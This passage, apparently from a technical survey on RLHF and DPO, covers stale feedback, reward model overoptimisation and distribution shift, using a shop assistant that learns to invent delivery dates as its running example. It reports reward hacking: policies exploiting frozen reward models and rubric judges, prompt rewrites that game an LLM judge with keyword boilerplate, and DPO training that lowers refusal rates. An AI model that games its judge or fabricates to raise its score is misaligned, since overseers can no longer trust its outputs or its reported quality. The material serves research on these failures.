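
This whole argument depends on the second step. If the shop's reward model could recognise fabrication and give each type of reply its own score, drift would do no harm. Even the March assistant fabricated 1% of the time, so unlimited March pairs would include unlimited examples of every type, and the fitted scores would converge to 0, 1 and −2, which are right for any mixture of replies.

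Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the correct judgment of each input stays the same. If the model being fitted can represent the truth, no method beats ordinary fitting to the old data by more than a constant factor, and reweighting the data is less efficient. If it can't, ordinary fitting loses this guarantee and reweighting can be the best choice.

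The proof depends on reward models being able to represent human preferences. Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough for this to hold approximately, while Ackermann and colleagues assume that it generally fails. Greater size helps with a preference that is merely complicated, but not with circular preferences, which no single scale can fit, or with labels from staff who had no means of checking the delivery dates. The proof also depends on the fitting problem being well behaved, which may not be true of neural networks. It therefore gives reason to doubt that drift always causes inconsistency, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model will be consistent.

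Even a reward model that can represent the truth has to learn it from finite data. Ge and colleagues find that its error on new inputs is roughly proportional to

Tr(I_new × I_old⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of old labels, and I_old and I_new are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information a label on an old or a new input gives about each parameter. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The result is large when labels on the new inputs depend on parameters that the old labels give little information about.

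Only about 200 of the 10,000 March pairs include a fabricated reply. Estimated from all 10,000, the padded score, relative to plain, has a standard error of about 0.04, while the fabricated score has one of about 0.24. The trace is 17.9, compared with 2 without drift, so the March pairs are as informative as about 1,120 May pairs, about ten times the 107 that reweighting gave. A reward model with a separate score for each type can learn from any informative pair, however uncommon that kind of pair has become. The value of stored labels therefore depends on the reward model as well as on the drift.

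### What a small KL divergence can hide

Developers most often track KL divergence, partly because the usual training penalty already uses it. But very different changes can produce the same value. If the May assistant had instead written 7% plain, 92% padded and 1% fabricated replies, the KL divergence from March would be 0.90, almost the same as before. But the judge's error rate would be 10.2% instead of 23.5%, and 10,000 March labels would be worth about 3,400 instead of 1,030.

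*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens rare, very large ones, while chi-squared divergence is sensitive to them. The natural logarithm of 30 is 3.4, and that of 10,000 is only 9.2. Chi-squared divergence therefore bounds KL divergence from above, but it can be arbitrarily large even when KL divergence is small.

Suppose the shop's assistant starts promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer. It did this in one in a million replies in March and does it in one in a hundred in May, while the relative frequencies of all other replies stay the same. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than a tenth of the figure in the main example. But C is about 101, so 10,000 March labels are worth about 99 fresh labels, and there is a 99% chance that none of the labeled March replies contains such a promise.

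Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that C is the measure that matters for a reward model. If the model's average squared error on score differences is e² for the old responses, its average error for the new ones is at most about the square root of C × e². The actual error may be far lower. For the shop's judge, the same reasoning guarantees only that the May error rate is below 82%, while the actual rate is 23.5%.

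They also give an example in which a KL penalty fails even though the reward model can represent the truth. One safe response has a true score of 0.5 and makes up half of the old policy's output. Two others, with true scores of 1 and 0, are so rare that n labelled pairs may well include neither. If neither appears, the labels can't show which is better, and the fitted reward model may score the wrong one higher.

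A policy trained with a KL penalty of strength β gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). With n = 1,000, the worthless response starts at 1 in 2,000. If β is about 0.07, the exponential factor is about a million for the worthless response and a thousand for the safe one, so each ends up with about half of the output. A penalty that includes chi-squared divergence limits the worthless response to around 1%. A much stronger KL penalty would also keep its share small, but would leave the policy close to where it began.

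In that example all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the problem comes from missing data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a different danger, a reward model that occasionally gives enormous scores. They call a distribution of scores heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

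Suppose that under the old policy the probability of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average score by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in a million responses raises the average at least as much, with an even smaller KL divergence. The responses may be no better than before, because the high scores can be pure error. If the scores are light-tailed, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

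This proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would receive extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only 0.026. Bounding the scores rules out the problem. Missing data is therefore the more pressing reason to distrust a small KL divergence, because bounded scores don't prevent it.

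KL divergence has one advantage over measures based on squared weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that if the log-weights cluster around their average, estimating an average for the new distribution takes roughly e^KL samples, and that calculations based on variance can greatly overestimate this number. For rare events, they replace the overall KL divergence with one calculated for the event alone. For the shop's fabricated replies, that is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, and e^4.6 is 100, the number of March replies the shop would have to read on average to find one fabricated reply. Calculating the divergence separately for the behaviours that matter most is a simple way to avoid overlooking changes in them when the overall average is small.

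### Feedback that came from another model

So far we have assumed that the stored responses came from the model at the start of training. Developers often use data from other models instead. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that this creates two shifts to measure, one from the data to the initial model and one from the data to the final model. The usual KL penalty compares the initial and final models, so it measures neither shift.

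Suppose the shop buys labels on replies with the March mixture from the table, but its own assistant starts at 32% plain, 40% padded and 28% fabricated, and ends training at 30%, 40% and 30%. The labels are a poor match even before training begins, because the initial model's KL divergence measured from the data is already 0.81 nats. For the final model it is 0.89 nats. The KL divergence between the initial and final models is only about 0.001 nats, which would look safe if the shop measured nothing else.

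Rashidinejad and Tian connect poor coverage with two kinds of failure. When a response has few labels, a bad one may look good by chance, so that training promotes it, or a good one may look bad, so that training suppresses something the initial model already did well. They prove that DPO and several related methods can suffer from both. In their example of the first failure, a single misleading label on a rare response is enough to cause it, and the resulting loss occurs with a probability of at least about 10%, however many labels other responses have. They consider this more realistic than the earlier example with two unlabelled responses, because ordinary training wouldn't change the score of a response that never appears in the data. Chi-squared regularisation can fail here too, because its guarantee assumes that the data came from the initial model.

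Their experiments give only mixed evidence about how much the first shift matters in practice. They compared existing datasets with data sampled from the initial model, and tested a method designed to discount poorly covered responses. In one pair of experiments, the method beat DPO on an automatic benchmark of response quality by 13.0 points with existing data and 6.3 with the model's own, which fits the theory. In the other pair, it beat DPO by 4.5 and 4.8 points. The initial models also differed between the two kinds of data, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the shift.

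Data from another model often comes without the probabilities needed to calculate weights, and the model that wrote it may no longer be available. A developer can still sort a sample of the stored responses and a sample from the current model into the same types and compare how common each type is. For the shop, 200 replies from each source would be enough to show that fabricated replies are much more common in its own assistant's output than in the data. The actual ratio is around thirty to one, but the estimate would be very imprecise because the sample from the data would be expected to contain only about two fabricated replies.

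## Training against a fixed reward model

The shop's assistant drifted between March and May because training rewarded the drift. Training moves a policy towards whatever its reward model scores highest, including overrated responses, and continues to do so unless someone corrects the reward model. Researchers saw this in video games several years before they measured it in language models.

### Early experiments with frozen reward models

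Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. The agents learned from comparisons between clips of play lasting one or two seconds. The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them only at the start, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

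Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in the agent's behaviour. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips didn't show, and the reward model had captured only part of what earns points. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and seldom scores, so the early clips probably contained much more evidence about losing points than about winning them. Bad labels can't be the cause, because in these tests a program labelled the clips using the real game score.

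Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen reward models under more favorable conditions. They first trained an agent and a reward model together on each of nine games, using up to 6,800 labels spread over the whole run. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better than under joint training in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward model's score rose while the real score collapsed.

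Leike and colleagues reprinted this result as an example of reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. They distinguish it from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the code. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues call it a "relearning failure" when a reward model fails after developers reuse it to train a new policy.

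The reward models in the three games had been good enough to train the first agents because new labels kept correcting them. Even in those runs, Ibarz and colleagues saw the real score dip while the reward model's score rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The dips were temporary because labellers could mark the exploitative play as bad once it became common. Only frozen reward models led to lasting exploitation. The experiments don't show how soon a language model would start to exploit a frozen reward model. The published curves show only one run per game, and an agent trained from scratch changes far more than a language model does during alignment training.

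### How training finds the errors

A policy doesn't need to look for mistakes in its judge, because ordinary training finds them. Consider the March reward model from the previous section, which awards 0.73 points per level of detail. Plain replies therefore score 0, padded replies 0.73 and fabricated replies 1.46, while their true scores are 0, 1 and −2. Suppose each round of training has three steps:

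1. The assistant writes many replies, in its current proportions.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each type by e^score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Real algorithms make smaller and noisier updates, but they push in the same direction. Starting from the March proportions, the rounds give these results:

| Rounds | Plain | Padded | Fabricated | Reward model's average score | True average score | KL divergence from March (nats) |
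|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 52.1% | 44.7% | 3.2% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 32.8% | 58.5% | 8.7% | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 17.1% | 63.4% | 19.5% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 56.5% | 36.1% | 0.94 | −0.16 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 26.4% | 72.8% | 1.26 | −1.19 | 3.06 |

In the first two rounds, the model mostly shifts from plain replies to padded ones, which staff also prefer, so true quality rises. But each round also roughly doubles the ratio of fabricated replies to padded ones. That ratio starts at 1 to 29, so the doubling hardly affects average quality at first. By the fifth round, fabricated replies outnumber padded ones. The reward model stays the same throughout, and the average score it gives rises every round.

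Making the overrated reply rarer at the start mostly delays the problem. If the March assistant had fabricated only one reply in a million, the fabricated replies would have needed about 13 more rounds to overtake the padded ones. In practice, training can only reinforce replies that the assistant writes, so a rare enough type may never become more common.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same sequence in language models. Once the policy reaches outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, superficial features dominate the score. They and many other researchers use "reward hacking" as a general name for this. They say it happens because a judge compresses many qualities into one number, so very different responses can receive the same score. The shop's reward model can't distinguish a real delivery date from an invented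 one.

### Why low error on old data is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on labelled pairs held back from fitting. The shop's March reward model would do well on such a test. It scores the wrong reply higher in only about 2% of March pairs, and its predicted preference probabilities are off by less than 4 percentage points on average. But the policy that maximises its score writes only fabricated replies, the worst type.

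The test result could be even better and the outcome no safer. If the March assistant had fabricated one reply in 10,000, the reward model would prefer the wrong reply in only about 0.02% of pairs, but the highest-scoring policy would still fabricate every reply. However low the average error on old responses is, it doesn't guarantee a good policy unless something also limits how far training can move the policy.

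If the reward model's score is never more than δ away from the true score, for any response the policy could write, then the response that training selects is at most 2δ worse than the best one. In the worst case, the reward model scores the selected response δ too high and the best response δ too low. Held-out March pairs can't establish such a limit on the largest error, because they contain few or no examples of the replies that matter most after training. The coverage coefficient from the previous section turns an average error into a guarantee, but only for policies that stay close to the old data.

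Training can also use a pessimistic reward model, which gives lower scores to responses for which it has little evidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses. Pessimism helps when the error comes from having too few labels. It wouldn't help the shop much, because the shop's reward model errs by failing to detect fabrication. The model has little statistical uncertainty to subtract, since thousands of March pairs support its estimate of 0.73 points per level of detail.

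### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far language models can be optimised against a reward model before quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, to stand in for human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to as many as 90,000 of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each frozen proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

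They optimised against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The model doesn't change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

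With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain over the starting model followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × ln d)

The values of a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement fades. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, since it implies infinitely fast improvement at the start, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

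By calculus, the best-of-n sampling curve peaks at d = a/(2b), half the distance at which its gain falls back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), about 37% of the distance at which its gain falls back to zero.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain in the second formula peaks at about 1.8, when d is about 4.5 (20 nats). It falls back to zero when d is about 12.2 (148 nats), and training beyond that leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. Stopping anywhere between 9 and 40 nats keeps more than 90% of the peak gain. But the location of the peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain there to 3.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a distance that was safe with one reward model will be safe with another.

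Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as they grew, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. More data helped too, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

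Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that today's much larger models would behave similarly. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws could fail to hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

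Part of the shortfall has nothing to do with staleness, because even an up-to-date judge makes random errors that training selects for. If a proxy's score equals the true score plus independent random noise, both following bell curves, each extra point on the proxy brings an average true gain of

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the true scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, each extra proxy point brings only two-thirds of a true point. Quality then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. This noise therefore can't explain the actual fall, which Gao and colleagues mostly attribute to responses moving outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. On this account, b mostly measures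 how much quality is lost by using old feedback on new behaviour.

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the selected answer was a sponge. With n = 100, it was a confused passage about a tornado that the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Most people would presumably choose the sponge. A single prompt is much noisier than the averages, but this one illustrates that the gold model also only approximates human judgment. The laws describe how far a proxy departs from the gold model and leave out any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

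The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found using win rates judged by GPT-4.

### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Aouad and colleagues propose a simple law for the effect of data size, where Gao and colleagues found none. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded each proxy's largest gold gain from best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Gains proportional to the number of comparisons or its square root fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

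Their theory gives an upper limit on the average gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit comes from two constraints. If true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy allowed a KL divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of which responses are best. The second constraint is the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt, where p is the share of possible responses relevant to that prompt. At best, the labels can be used to identify the best of those, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above average. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the labels can't be used to improve the policy further, although the policy can still move and do damage.

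If p is 1%, the shop's 10,000 pairs support about 5.3 nats, and another 10,000 would add only 0.7. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

These numbers don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. The theory treats every response's true score as independent, so a label on one apology gives no information about a similar one, whereas real reward models generalise. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from the starting model and didn't train a new policy. Reinforcement learning needs many more nats than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The more useful finding is that the limit grows slowly with the number of labels, so a large set of labels on old responses justifies only slightly more movement than a moderate set.

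### What a KL penalty and early stopping buy

Developers usually limit the movement with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As the previous section explained, this multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β), before rescaling. In the shop's example, k rounds of training multiply each starting probability by e^(k × score), which is the same result with β = 1/k. A penalty of 0.5 therefore leads to exactly the policy that the shop would get by stopping after two rounds.

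The experiments by Gao and colleagues came close to this idealised result. With various penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the score level off sooner, much as stopping early would have. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy from its recent version, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

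Staying close to the labelled responses also gives up improvement that would have been possible with a better judge, whichever method the developer uses. The shop's true score peaks at about 0.42 under the March reward model, but an assistant that always wrote padded replies would score 1.

Stopping when average quality peaks can also be a mistake. After two rounds, the shop's average is close to its highest, but only because the gain from extra padding offsets the harm from fabricated replies, which have risen from 1% to nearly 9%. If one invented delivery date harms the shop much more than a slightly terse reply, the shop should stop sooner or, better, get a reward model that can detect fabrication.

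Neither method indicates where the limit should be, so the shop needs some fresh judgments to choose β or a stopping point. Staff would prefer a reply from round two to one from round four about 58% of the time. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the shop would probably notice the decline. This requires far less labelling than collecting judgments throughout training, but it only helps the shop decide when to stop and doesn't repair the reward model.

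### Fixed judges in current training

When answers can be checked, developers can do without a learned reward model. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded it using rules that check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that if a model assigns the reward, the policy is more likely to find ways to exploit that model as training goes on. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers used no neural reward models in the large-scale reasoning stage, then added preference-based ones in the last stage for helpfulness and safety.

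Rules that check answers don't go stale as the policy changes, but they can still miss flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a valid derivation.

Open-ended answers have no such rule, so many developers prompt a language model, the judge, to score each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures something similar by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge every 20 training steps. It treats a widening gap as the sign of hacking because a fixed bias would shift the scores by a constant amount.

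That is true only if the bias is the same for every response. The shop's reward model has a fixed bias towards detail, but the average gap between its score and the true score rises from about −0.04 to 2.4 over six rounds as the replies change. A fixed bias can therefore do more harm as the policy moves towards the responses that the bias favours.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this with fixed judges on medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three newer models from different companies played no part in training. On the starting model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

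Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria on the starting model's responses. A judge's overall error rate before training may therefore greatly understate its error rate on the improvements that training later rewards.

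With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, although policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak judge in medicine.

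The types of mistake hardly changed during training. Judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they assumed something it never stated, or when it offered a loosely related idea. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. This resembles the shop's example, in which training makes an existing error more common without creating a new one. It also suggests that developers could look for the main weaknesses before training starts, although they would still have to monitor how often the policy exploits them.

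The agreement rate that developers report for a judge also depends on the sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt the developers tuned until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 sets of files. On the full collection of 54 software projects, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time. The study also found that a judge can be exploited without training the model being judged. A program that repeatedly rewrote another system's prompt raised that system's score by making it surround every explanation with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly.

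A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel of three models compare the starting model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

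About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking for false claims or unwanted material. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent this, so the link is a correlation, but it fits how rubrics go out of date. A rubric that puts little weight on penalizing padding and false claims may do little harm while a model writes short answers, and much more once training has taught the model to include everything the rubric might reward.

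## Training on a fixed set of preference pairs

DPO trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported that it matched or beat existing forms of RLHF with almost no tuning. DPO is also simpler and needs less compute, because it doesn't train a reward model or generate new responses. But this means that even the last update relies on responses collected before training began.

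### One pair under the DPO loss

DPO builds on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives each response its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled. Solving that formula for the score gives

score = β × ln(current probability / starting probability) + constant

where the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. Any policy therefore implies a score for every response, just as a reward model does. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and the loss for one pair becomes

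loss = −ln σ(β × (ln w₁ − ln w₂))

Here w₁ is the preferred response's current probability divided by its starting probability, w₂ is the same ratio for the rejected response, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the shop's staff preferred the apologetic reply A to reply B, which quotes the delivery terms. The starting model writes each of them 20% of the time, and β is 0.1. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at −ln(0.5), or 0.693. Training could lower it in very different ways:

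| | Reply A (preferred) | Reply B (rejected) | All other replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 |
| One outcome | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.626 |
| Another outcome | 10% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0.626 |

Both outcomes quadruple the probability of A, the preferred reply, relative to B, so they have the same loss. In one, the assistant writes A twice as often as before, while in the other it writes A half as often and most of its output is replies that nobody compared. The loss has no term for those replies, so how their probabilities change depends on the rest of the data and on how the network generalises. Real replies are long enough that any exact wording is extremely improbable, so nearly all of a model's output lies outside the stored pairs.

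With a single label per pair, the loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, however wide it gets. If many staff had compared A and B and 73% had chosen A, the loss would be lowest where β × (ln w₁ − ln w₂) equals 1. With β at 0.1, that means multiplying the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^10, or about 22,000. IPO, a related method, penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, so its loss rises once the gap passes that target.

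### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases in which the preferred responses become less likely even as the loss falls. They produced it even when training a model on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. When the two answers had opposite meanings, such as "Yes" preferred to "No", the preferred word still lost probability, but the words that gained notably were other spellings of "yes".

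A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose training can adjust only how positive the answer is, on a scale where "Yes" is +1, "No" is −1 and "Never" is −1.5. Training can then make "No" more likely relative to "Never" only by moving the model towards the positive end. If the model starts at 90% "No", 8% "Never" and 2% "Yes", a move of two units multiplies these by e^(−2), e^(−3) and e^2 before rescaling. "No" is now about 31 times as likely as "Never", up from about 11 times, as intended. But "Yes" has risen to 54% and "No" has fallen to 45%.

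Real networks can adjust far more than one thing, but the analysis by Razin and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. Training shifts probability towards whatever lies in the direction of the difference between the two responses, and the more alike the two are inside the model, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose. For longer responses, they derived a similarity score. They sum the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. This requires only one pass of the model over a dataset. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred responses' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. How much the wording of the two responses differed did not predict the effect.

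Training on fixed pairs can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the pairs favour refusal. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each model write two responses to every request in a set of unsafe ones. They labelled refusing as better than complying, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on requests held back from training. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses had been refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented it, but filtering increased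 refusals more.

All the data in that experiment was up to date, because the models had written the responses themselves just before training. The failure did not occur with human-checked responses from a mixture of other models. Fresh pairs are therefore not automatically safe, and they may become riskier as a policy grows more consistent, because two samples from it are then more likely to be nearly identical.

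However, a fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a bad sign. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) gives an example in which the best response is missing from the data. Because the policy generalises along a simple scale, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in the data while raising that of the missing one.

The shop's replies fit this pattern, but the result is worse. Suppose the policy can adjust only its level of detail, the one feature the March reward model used, and staff still mildly prefer padded replies to plain ones. With β at 0.1, DPO fitted to unlimited March pairs would lower the share of padded replies from 29% to 2% and raise the share of fabricated ones from 1% to 98%. The same training would have been a great success if the most detailed replies had been unusually helpful instead of fabricated.

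*Direct Preference Optimization* reported a slight late decline in performance in one experiment but left open whether the method suffers from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed that it does. Researchers trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method at seven settings of β. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With loose penalties, most of the largest models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, and IPO held up better than the other two methods. Win rates also rose and then fell as the preferred responses became less probable, so some of that fall in probability accompanied real improvement.

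These experiments also show that it is hard to know when to stop training. Among models of the same size, a policy's win rate had no clear relation to its DPO loss or to how accurately it ranked labelled pairs. A developer who tracks only those two numbers could train well past the peak win rate without noticing, so a person or another model has to judge the policy's current outputs.

### The puzzle of new responses and old judgments

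Methods that sample new responses during training usually do better than DPO on stored pairs. This is surprising because a reward model, rather than people, usually judges the new responses, and developers have fitted it to the same stored pairs that DPO would use. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do, and only new human labels, not the policy's own samples, would add more.

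Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and reinforcement learning against a fitted reward model end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same sets of scores and training finds the exact optimum. In the shop's simplified assistant, for example, DPO on the March pairs with β at 0.5 gives exactly the mixture of replies that the March reward model produced with the same penalty. Any advantage of online training must therefore come from a condition of the theorem that fails in practice.

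Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured that advantage under controlled conditions. They used a large gold preference model to relabel four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label responses sampled from the current policy. Both kinds of training used the IPO loss, so the main difference was where the responses came from. They compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could score higher simply by moving further from it.

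At a given KL divergence, the online policies were generally better. The best online policy beat the best offline one on all four datasets, even though the comparison covered many settings for offline training and only one for online. The margin was wide for summaries and helpfulness and narrower for the other two datasets.

They then tested whether online training did better simply because its data contained a better range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, this data would reproduce the online run exactly. Shuffled, it worked little better than the old pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The responses and labels were identical in both cases, so the difference came from when the policy received them. After shuffling,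 the policy could receive pairs from much earlier or later in the run, containing responses it was unlikely to write at that point.

Training on better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset from the final online policy's responses, which were much better than the original ones, and labelled it with the gold model. Offline training on this dataset produced a model only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair. The shop might therefore gain less from buying pairs of excellent replies from a stronger assistant than from labelling its own assistant's mediocre ones.

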